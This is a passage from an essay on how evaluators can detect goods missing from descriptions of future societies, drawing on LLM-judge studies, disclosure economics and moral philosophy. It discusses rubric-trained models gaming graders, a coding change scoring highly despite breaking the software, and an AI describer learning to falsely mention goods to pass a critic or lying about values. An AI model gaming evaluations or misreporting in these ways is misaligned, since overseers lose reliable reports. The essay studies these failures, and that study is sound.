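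*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes closer to that. It examines whether a reviewer can tell that a list of acceptable answers written by a language model is complete. Its central argument applies equally well to values. Suppose an evaluator can name any candidate good, and an infallible oracle will say whether it matters. The evaluator names friendship, novelty and thirty others. The oracle's answers would be the same whether the goods it confirmed are all there are or there is one more that the evaluator never named, so the evaluator, however clever, can't tell from those answers whether the list is complete.

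By this argument, neither people nor machines can guarantee that a description leaves nothing out. They may still notice a gap, and the reviewers in the paper's experiments did volunteer additions. Someone who knew there were exactly forty goods could also tell that a list of thirty-nine was incomplete, though not what to add, but nobody has such a number for values.

The reviewers' additions were often wrong. Models with 72 billion parameters proposed an average of 5.46 spurious additions per item. This would be a serious problem with a description of a future, because such a description omits nearly everything and a model can always find something to add. If conscious experience appears among trivial ones on a list of two hundred omissions, the evaluator may well skip it.

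The model would therefore have to rank what it finds. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models' agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another pair of models, given written grading instructions, reached 0.66 on a different set of details. These results are another reason for the evaluator to mark in advance which items would ruin the future if they were missing.

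No published study seems to have given language models a description of a future and measured whether they name the goods it lacks. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by writing two versions of a utopia, one that guarantees friendship and one that doesn't mention it, and counting how often a model brings up friendship in each case.

There is some reason to expect language models to identify the goods discussed so far when a description omits them, because their training text very likely includes discussion of *Value is Fragile*, Nozick's machine and Bostrom's Disneyland without children. A model only has to recall what philosophers had to discover, that a cheerful description might leave out conscious experience. It also doesn't need to have been lonely, or to have met lonely people, to produce the word "friendship". If somebody asks it what is missing, this gives it an advantage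 over the engineer.

Discovery is much harder to test, because researchers who could recognise the right answer would already have the value on their list. One option is to test a model trained only on text from before 1974, when Nozick published his experience machine thought experiment. If the model generated the objection that people in a pleasant future might have lost contact with reality, that would be some evidence of discovery, although it could have learned the worry from earlier writing about illusion.

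### Inventories drawn from models

Researchers have also used language models to compile large lists of values. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on about 31,000 situations written by people, which produced some 218,000 entries. Lying to a friend to spare their feelings, for instance, involves both honesty and friendship. Most of the entries repeat a value in a new setting, so the list contains far fewer than 218,000 distinct goods.

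An evaluator could use the method directly by submitting a description of a future as the situation, but the values would then come from the text. A description of health, safety and light work is likely to bring up health, safety and leisure, as the bicycle descriptions did for the students. The researchers asked human annotators to write in any values that GPT-4 had missed. If annotators added none, that would be weak evidence that nothing was missing, because they had just read a plausible list, and business students who saw sample objectives overlooked more of their own.

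For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to extract the values that the company's assistant, Claude, stated or showed in its replies across several hundred thousand real, anonymised conversations. They found 3,307 distinct values and grouped them under five headings: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

This list is much longer than the list of 136 aspects of wellbeing, but it is a worse checklist for evaluating futures because it records how an assistant behaves at work. Many of the most common entries, such as professionalism and clarity, are means to other things. The method can find only values that come up in conversation, and goods that everyone takes for granted rarely do. For example, people ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet or soften an email, but they seldom ask for anything that would lead it to say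 that somebody should be there to have experiences.

Both inventories are useful for jogging the memory, which is step 4 of the procedure for questioning a description. An evaluator could also ask a model what each entry presupposes, which might be more useful than asking it for more entries.

### Training and grading against a written list

Developers increasingly train language models using a *rubric*, or list of criteria. In the simplest arrangement, a model answers a request, a judge scores the answer against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the rubric omits something important, the theorem on omitted attributes suggests that training could make answers worse in that respect.

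The early results are mostly good. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues generated a checklist for each request and used scores on those checklists to train a fairly small model. The model improved on all five benchmarks, including gains of four and six percentage points on two tests of following instructions. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, where judges compare whole answers, rose by three points.

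The Arena-Hard gain suggests that the model's answers did not get worse in ways the checklists did not cover. But the judges on Arena-Hard are language models, and if they overlook omissions as the medical judges did, they could miss such a decline. A better test would train a model on half the criteria in a rubric and have people score it on the other half. Without such tests, there is little direct evidence either way about unlisted criteria.

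Grading can miss a serious fault. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method for scoring software changes by reading them against criteria, without running the program. One change to Astropy, a package for astronomers, added the requested feature but also put a badly indented line elsewhere in the code, which stopped the software from loading. The change still scored 0.943 out of 1.

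As the paper points out, an ordinary syntax checker could have caught the fault, so reading code isn't hopeless as a method. It was used here without an independent check that the code would load. The case also illustrates the multiplicative view, since a program that won't start is worth nothing however good its features are. Software developers can discover such a fault by running the program, but an evaluator can't try out a future before approving it.

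### Does it help that models understand human values?

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models should make people less worried about goods missing from an AI's goals. He was arguing against researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. They had long considered it hard to write an explicit function that separates valuable outcomes from worthless ones, largely because human values are so complex.

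Barnett argued that GPT-4 already came close to providing a specification of human values. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He thought people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He claimed that MIRI had expected two difficulties, specifying human values and getting an AI to pursue them, and that the first had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand them.

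Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said that it is relatively straightforward to get human values into an AI's predictions but hard to get them into its preferences, and that the complexity of values matters because it makes the second task more delicate. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

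Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had written an essay years earlier about a genie that knows what its owner wants and doesn't care. In the discussion, he said the main problem was getting a superintelligence to pursue any chosen goal. He thought good language understanding would be major news only if someone could show how it helps with that. One commenter compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good, which also takes very little code. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model into the system making the decision.

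The difference between knowing what people value and caring about it matters less for an AI critic than for an AI that acts. A critic that only predicts people's objections is still useful, as long as its predictions reach the evaluator. Barnett recognised this condition when he stressed that GPT-4 gave its judgments openly, because an AI that understood human values might still lie or stay silent.

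But his proposal doesn't guard against omissions. Somebody has to describe an outcome before a model can judge whether it is good. If the description leaves out friendship, the model gets the same incomplete account that the engineer read. The engineer also understood human values, in that he would have answered correctly if anyone had asked him about friends. A judge "about as good as humans" may share the human habit of considering only what the description mentions.

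Barnett's evidence bears more directly on the fourth premise, that the missing good will not appear unless someone asks for it. Restating his argument a year later, he emphasised that language models generally carry out instructions as the user intended. An AI like that, told to found a healthy and safe settlement, would probably not found one where people had no friends. Vojta Kovarik, another participant, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the issue was whether this would remain true of much more powerful systems under far heavier pressure to achieve results. So far the evidence covers goods that ordinary users have in mind and systems much weaker than one that could shape a civilisation.

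### When the critic resembles the describer

An evaluator may ask a language model to criticise a description that the same model wrote. Saunders and colleagues trained each model to do both jobs, expecting that the critic would then have access to any mistake the writer "knows about". Their larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault.

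Asking the model to criticise its description helps if it left friendship out to save space, because it has the information and may supply it when asked. It does not help if the model never registered that the evaluator cares about friendship, because the critic then has the same gap. Suppose a describer omits an essential good in one case in five, and a critic overlooks such an omission one time in five. If their failures are unrelated, the omission gets past both in 4 per cent of cases. If the critic fails whenever the describer does, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 20 per cent.

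Using another company's model is better than using the same one, but the two may still fail in related ways, since most large models learn from much the same text and work by attention. In both model families that Fox and colleagues tried, the medical judges found additions more easily than omissions. Shared origins can also affect the measurements. *IatroBench* used a version of Claude Opus to score answers, including those by Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest omission score. That model may have omitted the least, but a scorer that tended to miss the same things would also have given it a low score.

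If developers then train the describer until the critic flags nothing, passing the critic becomes part of the training target, like passing the extra checks in the search for a settlement. The describer could learn to mention friendship in every description, even of places where nobody has a friend.

Listing what matters before looking at the description offers some protection against missing what it leaves out. In Fox and colleagues' step-by-step method, a model lists the facts from the transcript before they are compared with the note. An evaluator can likewise have several models, as well as people, write lists before reading the description, and then have a model apply the removal test to each item. If no sentence in the description rules out the loss of an item, the evaluator still has to ask someone who knows the facts, such as whether the settlers have friends.

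## What to conclude when a description stays silent

The woman who wants to know whom the settlers have dinner with may ask the person giving the description and get no answer. She then has to decide what to conclude from the silence. Economists have studied the same decision in markets where a seller knows more about the goods than the buyer and can choose what to mention.

### When silence is bad news

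In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sceptical buyers can get sellers to reveal almost everything they know. Suppose many describers each offer a settlement, and the settlements' friendship scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A describer can prove its settlement's score or leave friendship out, but it can't lie. It wants the evaluator to rate the settlement as highly as possible.

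If the evaluator treats silence as an average score, 0.5, every describer with a score above 0.5 does better by speaking. Only those below 0.5 stay silent, and their average is 0.25. Once the evaluator realises this and treats silence as 0.25, the describers between 0.25 and 0.5 speak up too, and the average among those still silent falls to 0.125. After ten such rounds it is below 0.0005, and eventually only the describer of a friendless settlement has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this *unravelling*. It implies that the woman should assume the worst until somebody proves otherwise. If she holds the multiplicative view and thinks friendship indispensable, an unanswered question is enough reason to reject the settlement.

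The rule is only as good as the conditions behind it, and descriptions of the future meet some of them badly.

*The evaluator must be able to check the answer.* If describers could claim any score without proof, they would all claim the top score of 1, and the evaluator would learn nothing. A visitor can find out who eats with whom, but there is no agreed test for conscious experience, so a describer whose settlers feel a great deal can't prove it. Silence on that point is consistent both with settlers who feel a great deal and with settlers who feel nothing, so it gives the evaluator no reason to change their mind.

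*Reporting takes no effort.* Suppose instead that the effort of reporting on friendship counts as a loss of 0.1 to the describer. A describer with a score of 0.2 then ends up with 0.1 if it reports, which is also the average score of describers below 0.2. Silence therefore indicates an average score of 0.1 rather than 0. That change is small, but a describer with hundreds of goods to report has to omit most of them, however well the future scores on them. A direct question removes most of the loss, because the answer takes one sentence and the describer knows somebody wants it. The woman should therefore treat an unanswered question as a much worse sign than a gap in a short summary.

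The argument assumes that the describer knows the answer. If a quarter of describers have no idea whether their settlers have friends, the evaluator should infer a value of about 0.33 from silence, because they can't tell the ignorant describers from those with something to hide. Katja Grace's well-meaning genie is an ignorant describer when it hasn't noticed the feature its owner would hate.

Treating silence about a good as evidence that the good is missing assumes that the describer wants approval. A describer that hoped for a refusal would not mention excellent friendships, and one that didn't care might leave out anything.

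The evaluator also has to know that the dimension exists. The woman does and the engineer doesn't.

### Too little suspicion

Even when all these conditions hold, people tend to interpret silence too favourably. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in pairs. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or kept quiet. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the number was.

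In theory, only a sender with a 1 should keep quiet. If all senders kept quiet, their average number would be 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would speak. The average for the rest would then be 2, so those with a 3 would speak, followed by those with a 2. In practice, senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, both in their guesses and in what they said they believed.

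The receivers knew that the sender had withheld a number and still guessed too high, whereas in omission neglect readers don't notice that anything is missing. Guessing too high also encourages senders to stay silent. If receivers always guess 3 when they hear nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, and the guesses are then too high by 1.5 on average.

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to people who don't get repeated feedback. A receiver who learns the true number after each silence can become more suspicious, but someone who approves a civilisation only once can't learn this way, so the version without feedback is closer to the evaluator's position. The game is otherwise very different from judging a future, since a student guessing a number for a little money has no reason to hope that the number is high. An evaluator who already likes a future may interpret silence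 even more generously than the students did.

Something similar seems to happen in cinemas. In a 2012 paper, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films. Withholding a film from critics before release was associated with box-office takings 10 to 30 per cent higher, followed by disappointed audiences. Some film-goers apparently didn't take the absence of reviews as a warning.

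One reason may be that the argument needs so many steps. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper derive unravelling from the assumption that players are cautious in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*. Each player acts sensibly while giving some weight to everything a sensible opponent might still do, and each round of this reasoning builds on the one before. An evaluator who stops after the first round takes silence to mean 0.25 and overrates everything worse than that. An evaluator can skip these rounds by adopting the rule of giving no credit without proof.

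### When the evaluator has never thought of the good

Heifetz and colleagues also find that unravelling can fail when a player is unaware of something.

The woman, who is only uncertain, might think there is a 60 per cent chance that the settlers have friends, and lower that to 10 per cent when nobody answers her. The engineer has no estimate to lower because he hasn't thought of friendship. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) sets out how theorists represent his unawareness. They draw an ordinary game as a tree, with a branch for everything that might happen. They draw a game with unawareness as a forest, with one tree for each level of awareness, and a player may reason in a smaller tree that lacks whatever they are unaware of. The describer's tree has one branch where the describer reports on friendship and another where it doesn't. The engineer's tree has neither branch, so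 nothing in it represents the describer's silence about friendship.

To see how this affects the describer's choice, suppose that only health and friendship matter, that the settlement scores 0.8 for health, and that the engineer judges it by health alone unless somebody mentions friendship.

| Friendship score | Rating if nobody mentions friendship | Rating if the describer reports it (goods average) | Rating if the describer reports it (goods multiply) |
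|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the engineer averages the goods, a describer gains by reporting any friendship score above 0.8, and the others keep quiet. Their friendship scores average 0.4, which makes their settlements worth 0.6 on average, but the engineer rates each of these settlements at 0.8. No more describers then start reporting their scores, because he never lowers his estimate in response to silence.

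Suppose an engineer rates a settlement by multiplying together scores from 0 to 1 for the goods its description mentions. No describer then gains by mentioning friendship, because a perfect score leaves the total unchanged and any lower score reduces it. All the describers may therefore leave friendship out, however good or bad it is in their settlements. A better-informed reader can learn almost nothing from this silence in a description written to please such engineers, and she would be wrong to assume the worst before asking.

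Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, find a similar silence in a model of contracts. A principal, such as a buyer, must offer terms to a supplier whose costs she doesn't know, and the supplier can first make her aware of cost levels she hadn't considered. Suppliers may want to mention higher costs, since these make their own look better. But when the buyer is unaware only of *lower* costs, no supplier tells her about them, whatever its own costs, even though the suppliers are honest and the buyer is rational.

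Competition between describers may do better. Suppose settlement A scores 0.8 for health and 1 for friendship, while settlement B scores 0.85 and 0.1. The engineer, considering only health, prefers B. A's describer now has a good reason to mention friendship, even if the engineer multiplies the scores, because A stays at 0.8 and he will start to wonder about B. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) lists applications of this kind of theory, including work by Schipper and Hee Yeul Woo on election campaigns. In their model, competition between candidates is necessary to make voters aware of an issue they hadn't thought about, but voters who are only uncertain where the candidates stand can learn this without it.

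Rivalry is no help, though, if none of the describers has thought of the missing good, or if every future on offer lacks it.

### Past utopias and present catastrophes

Goods that nobody has thought of are hard to count, but history gives some idea of how often people have approved of societies that later generations found appalling. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) observes that fiction and philosophy since Plato's *Republic* have produced scores of supposed utopias that now look dystopian. MacAskill expects today's utopias to look just as bad to people with a better understanding.

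Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) is a good test because it describes its island in such detail. The Utopians work six hours a day, share their goods and despise gold. They also keep bondmen, two to every farming household. Some are prisoners of war, some are criminals, and others are poor foreigners who prefer bondage in Utopia to their lives at home. A citizen who repeatedly leaves his district without a permit can become a bondman. The bondmen wear chains. They slaughter the cattle because the citizens believe killing animals would wear away their own compassion.

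Scholars disagree about how much More himself admired Utopia. But his narrator admires it and earlier condemned England for hanging thieves, so he could present bondage as the humane alternative to hanging.

The book mentions this loss openly, in its description of the chains. More's first readers also knew that freedom is valuable, since bondage would otherwise have made no sense as a punishment. They knew that some people lacked it, but gave this little weight when those people were convicts and captives. Something similar is true of novelty. The narrator says that whoever knows one Utopian city knows them all, and he means it as praise.

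Past utopias are therefore better evidence that evaluators weigh known facts badly than that descriptions hide those facts. They do suggest that a value inventory should also ask who lacks each good. An evaluator who asks "Is there freedom?" about More's island can get a truthful yes, and has to ask "Who doesn't have it?" to bring up the bondmen. A vaguer description than More's might not mention them at all.

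Evan Williams (2015) makes a more general argument in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many ordinary members of a society bear some responsibility. He gives two reasons for thinking that Western societies are probably committing one without knowing it.

The *inductive* argument is that our society is probably committing serious wrongs without recognising them, because nearly every other society has. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Most people who took part in such wrongs probably thought well of themselves, and people today have no better way of seeing their own blind spots. The first generation to get everything right, if there is one, would presumably have parents who got nearly everything right. Williams doubts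 that his generation is the first, since his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

The *disjunctive* argument is based on the number of ways a society can go wrong. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of each of fifteen independent claims, such as that their country's prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that its treatment of animals is not one. The chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so at least one is more likely than not to be false.

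The 46 per cent figure depends on its assumptions. With 99 per cent confidence in each claim, the chance that all fifteen are true rises to 86 per cent. Williams thinks his own figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer and some of the possible mistakes exclude one another, as when punishments might be too harsh or too lenient. That exclusion makes it more likely that at least one mistake occurs. But mistakes can also share a cause. If the fifteen claims were either all true or all false, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 5 per cent.

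The strongest disagreement is about whether there are moral truths to be mistaken about. Williams writes for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever people think. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post about his article, accepts that people a century from now may see moral catastrophes in 2025, but denies that their view would be the only true one. This objection is weaker against the worry that a description leaves out what matters, because that worry is about what matters by the evaluator's own standards.

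A bigger limitation here is that most of the possible catastrophes on the list are familiar controversies, such as abortion, prisons, world poverty and war, which people have already thought about. Williams does offer one possibility that few readers will have considered. The bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain might let a dominant consciousness in one half give orders to a subordinate one in the other, rather than uniting them in one mind. In that case, the United States contains some 300 million frustrated people whom nobody has tried to help. He presents this only as an example of what a true blind spot might look like. It is also the reverse of Disneyland without children, since experience would be present where everyone assumes there is none.

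Anyone who has read that paragraph may be uncertain about the possibility but is no longer unaware of it. All evidence about unawareness has this problem. The examples are always possibilities that somebody has since thought of, so they may understate how many remain unnoticed.

### Holding back some confidence

An evaluator can know that there are goods they have never considered without being able to name any. One response is to extend the sceptical rule and assume the worst about everything the description omits, but then no future could pass, since no description mentions every good. A milder response is to keep a *reserve*, which means marking down a favourable verdict to allow for goods that nobody has listed.

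Suppose an evaluator rates a proposed future at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.5, but fears that the proposed future lacks some unlisted good without which it would be worth nothing. The proposed future still rates higher if the chance of this is below 37.5 per cent. For example, a 30 per cent chance lowers its rating to 0.56, while a 40 per cent chance lowers it to 0.48, which is below the alternative.

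The description can't show which figure for the reserve is right, so someone who dislikes a proposal can raise the reserve until the proposal fails. The overlap between independent lists gives only a minimum number of missing goods and misses those that everybody overlooks. The evaluator can at least choose a figure before reading the description and state the figure at which the verdict would change. Others can then argue about whether the chance of such a loss is above 37.5 per cent.

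The evaluator also has to apply a reserve to the alternative. If she marks down both futures by the same proportion, the one at 0.8 stays ahead of the one at 0.5, however large the reserve. Only a difference between the two reserves can change the order. The alternative is often a continuation of the present, which may also lack goods that people can't miss because they have never had them. If Williams is right, the present may well also contain a catastrophe.

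A future that departs further from lives people know may still warrant a larger reserve. Present societies contain some goods that nobody has ever listed, because these societies developed around people who enjoyed those goods and would have complained about losing them. The present certainly contains conscious experience, although all four of the published inventories compared earlier omit it. A future designed from a list, or a marketing world chosen for how it looks, may lack the goods that its description omits. The reserve should therefore be small for a proposal to plant more trees and large for one to replace the population with something more efficient. This reasoning can turn into the status quo bias that researchers suspected in the experience-machine surveys, so an evaluator should be able to say which change in people's lives justifies a larger reserve.

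Refusing everything would not protect a society from moral error. Williams considers a society that tries to avoid wrongdoing by affecting the world as little as possible. It might commit fewer crimes, but it would fail in any duty to make things better, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents. Guarding against each possible mistake separately doesn't work either, because precautions compete for money and often conflict, and nobody can guard against a mistake they haven't thought of. Moorhouse and MacAskill include excessive vigilance among the ways a future could go wrong. A society obsessed with avoiding moral error might become so meddling and fearful that it stifled the freedom and openness it needs in order to improve.

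### Keeping the future open to revision

If evaluators can't be sure of catching a missing good beforehand, they can prefer futures in which people could still supply it afterwards. Williams recommends this for societies that may be committing a wrong they haven't identified. He says they should save resources for moral emergencies, as they do for military ones, and avoid building things they can't easily change. He criticises American towns that people can get around only by car, because they would have to be almost completely rebuilt if cars turned out to be a mistake.

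His example from law is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have changed this. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since they might turn out to be wrong. Legislators could instead give laws a *sunset clause*, so that a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it.

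A flexible design usually gives up some value, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether anybody will notice that a good is missing. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a future lacks an essential good. A fixed design is worth 0.8 if the good is there and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.56. A flexible design is worth 0.7 if the good is there, but if it isn't, the inhabitants may notice and correct it.

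| Chance that inhabitants find and repair the fault | Flexible design | Fixed design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

With these figures, the flexible design is better only if the chance of repair is above one in three. An evaluator who reads that a future is "reversible" should therefore ask who would want to reverse it, and how they would find out that they should. Williams treats recognising a wrong as a separate task from correcting it. Suppose a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that spare them. This knowledge doesn't help dolphins until the three have talked and somebody has convinced the fishermen. Williams thinks societies should be willing to make sacrifices as large as those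 made in a war, including some loss of privacy and comfort, to speed up intellectual progress. He admits that such measures might also need reversing.

MacAskill bases an aim for society on this idea. He calls it *viatopia*, a stage at which society is heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet say what that future would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that an education will keep options open. In the Forethought essay, he contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. He proposes this aim because AI far more capable than any human may arrive, which he expects would force a great many decisions in a short time.

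The footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They also mention one possible form, Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, nobody can impose their ideal on others, and anyone may leave.

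Evaluators need to know less to recognise a viatopia than a utopia, since they don't have to identify every good in advance. But they still have to judge it from a description, which can also have gaps. MacAskill provisionally lists five things that would be useful to a society whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific and technological ability, coordination that avoids war, gains from trade, and very low risk of catastrophe. Disneyland without children, a society with nobody in it, could have all five. His further conditions include leaving a wide variety of futures possible and cultivating people's ability to reflect on their values. These rule out such a society, provided that "people" means what the evaluator takes it to mean.

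Keeping a society open to change also requires limiting what it can easily change. A society that can change anything can abolish elections, free inquiry or the right to leave, so MacAskill wants enough stability to stop people overturning these arrangements easily. Some part of a viatopia must then resist revision, and that part might lack a good that its founders overlooked. One reader of the newsletter proposed that society should never settle on a final answer, in case its grand vision was narrow and it knew too little to notice. That would protect against a premature choice, but it would also mean never giving up a fallback to pursue something better, so society could miss out on improvements that require commitment.

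A Last Judge, whose approval is irrevocable, has only the reserve, and perhaps the option of refusing until somebody offers a smaller first step.

### Asking the people who live there

A revisable future depends on people reporting what is wrong with it. The settlers know whether they have friends, even if neither the describer nor the evaluator thought to ask. So an evaluator could require that inhabitants can speak freely, that someone outside hears them, and that a serious objection reopens the decision.

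How strongly the inhabitants' contentment suggests that nothing essential is missing depends on how they came to be content. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an essential good is missing. If inhabitants would object 60 per cent of the time when it is missing, and 10 per cent of the time (for some other reason) when it isn't, an objection raises the chance to 72 per cent and no objection lowers it to 16 per cent. But if somebody has shaped the inhabitants to be satisfied, so that they object 10 per cent of the time in either case, the chance stays at 30 per cent whether or not they object.

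Most of the losses discussed earlier are ones that the people affected would not report. People who relive one afternoon without remembering it have no complaint, and people who have forgotten the tank would say that their lives are real. A population that felt nothing might still report being happy in every survey. This can also happen without technology. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the wrongs of past societies were often not obvious even to the victims, because the victims shared the beliefs that justified them.

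An objection is therefore stronger evidence than a lack of objections. Reports are also stronger evidence when they come from people who have lived both inside and outside the settlement and remember both, because they can compare the two. Nozick's right to leave helps for this reason, but only where people know what they would be leaving for. An evaluator might insist that nobody alter the inhabitants' memories or wishes in the first generations, or that part of the population remain unaltered, so that somebody can still miss what the others have lost.

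These safeguards protect best against the loss of goods that people once had. The settlers' grandchildren may never have seen a friendship, and if nobody tells them about it, they will not know to ask about it, just as the engineer did not.
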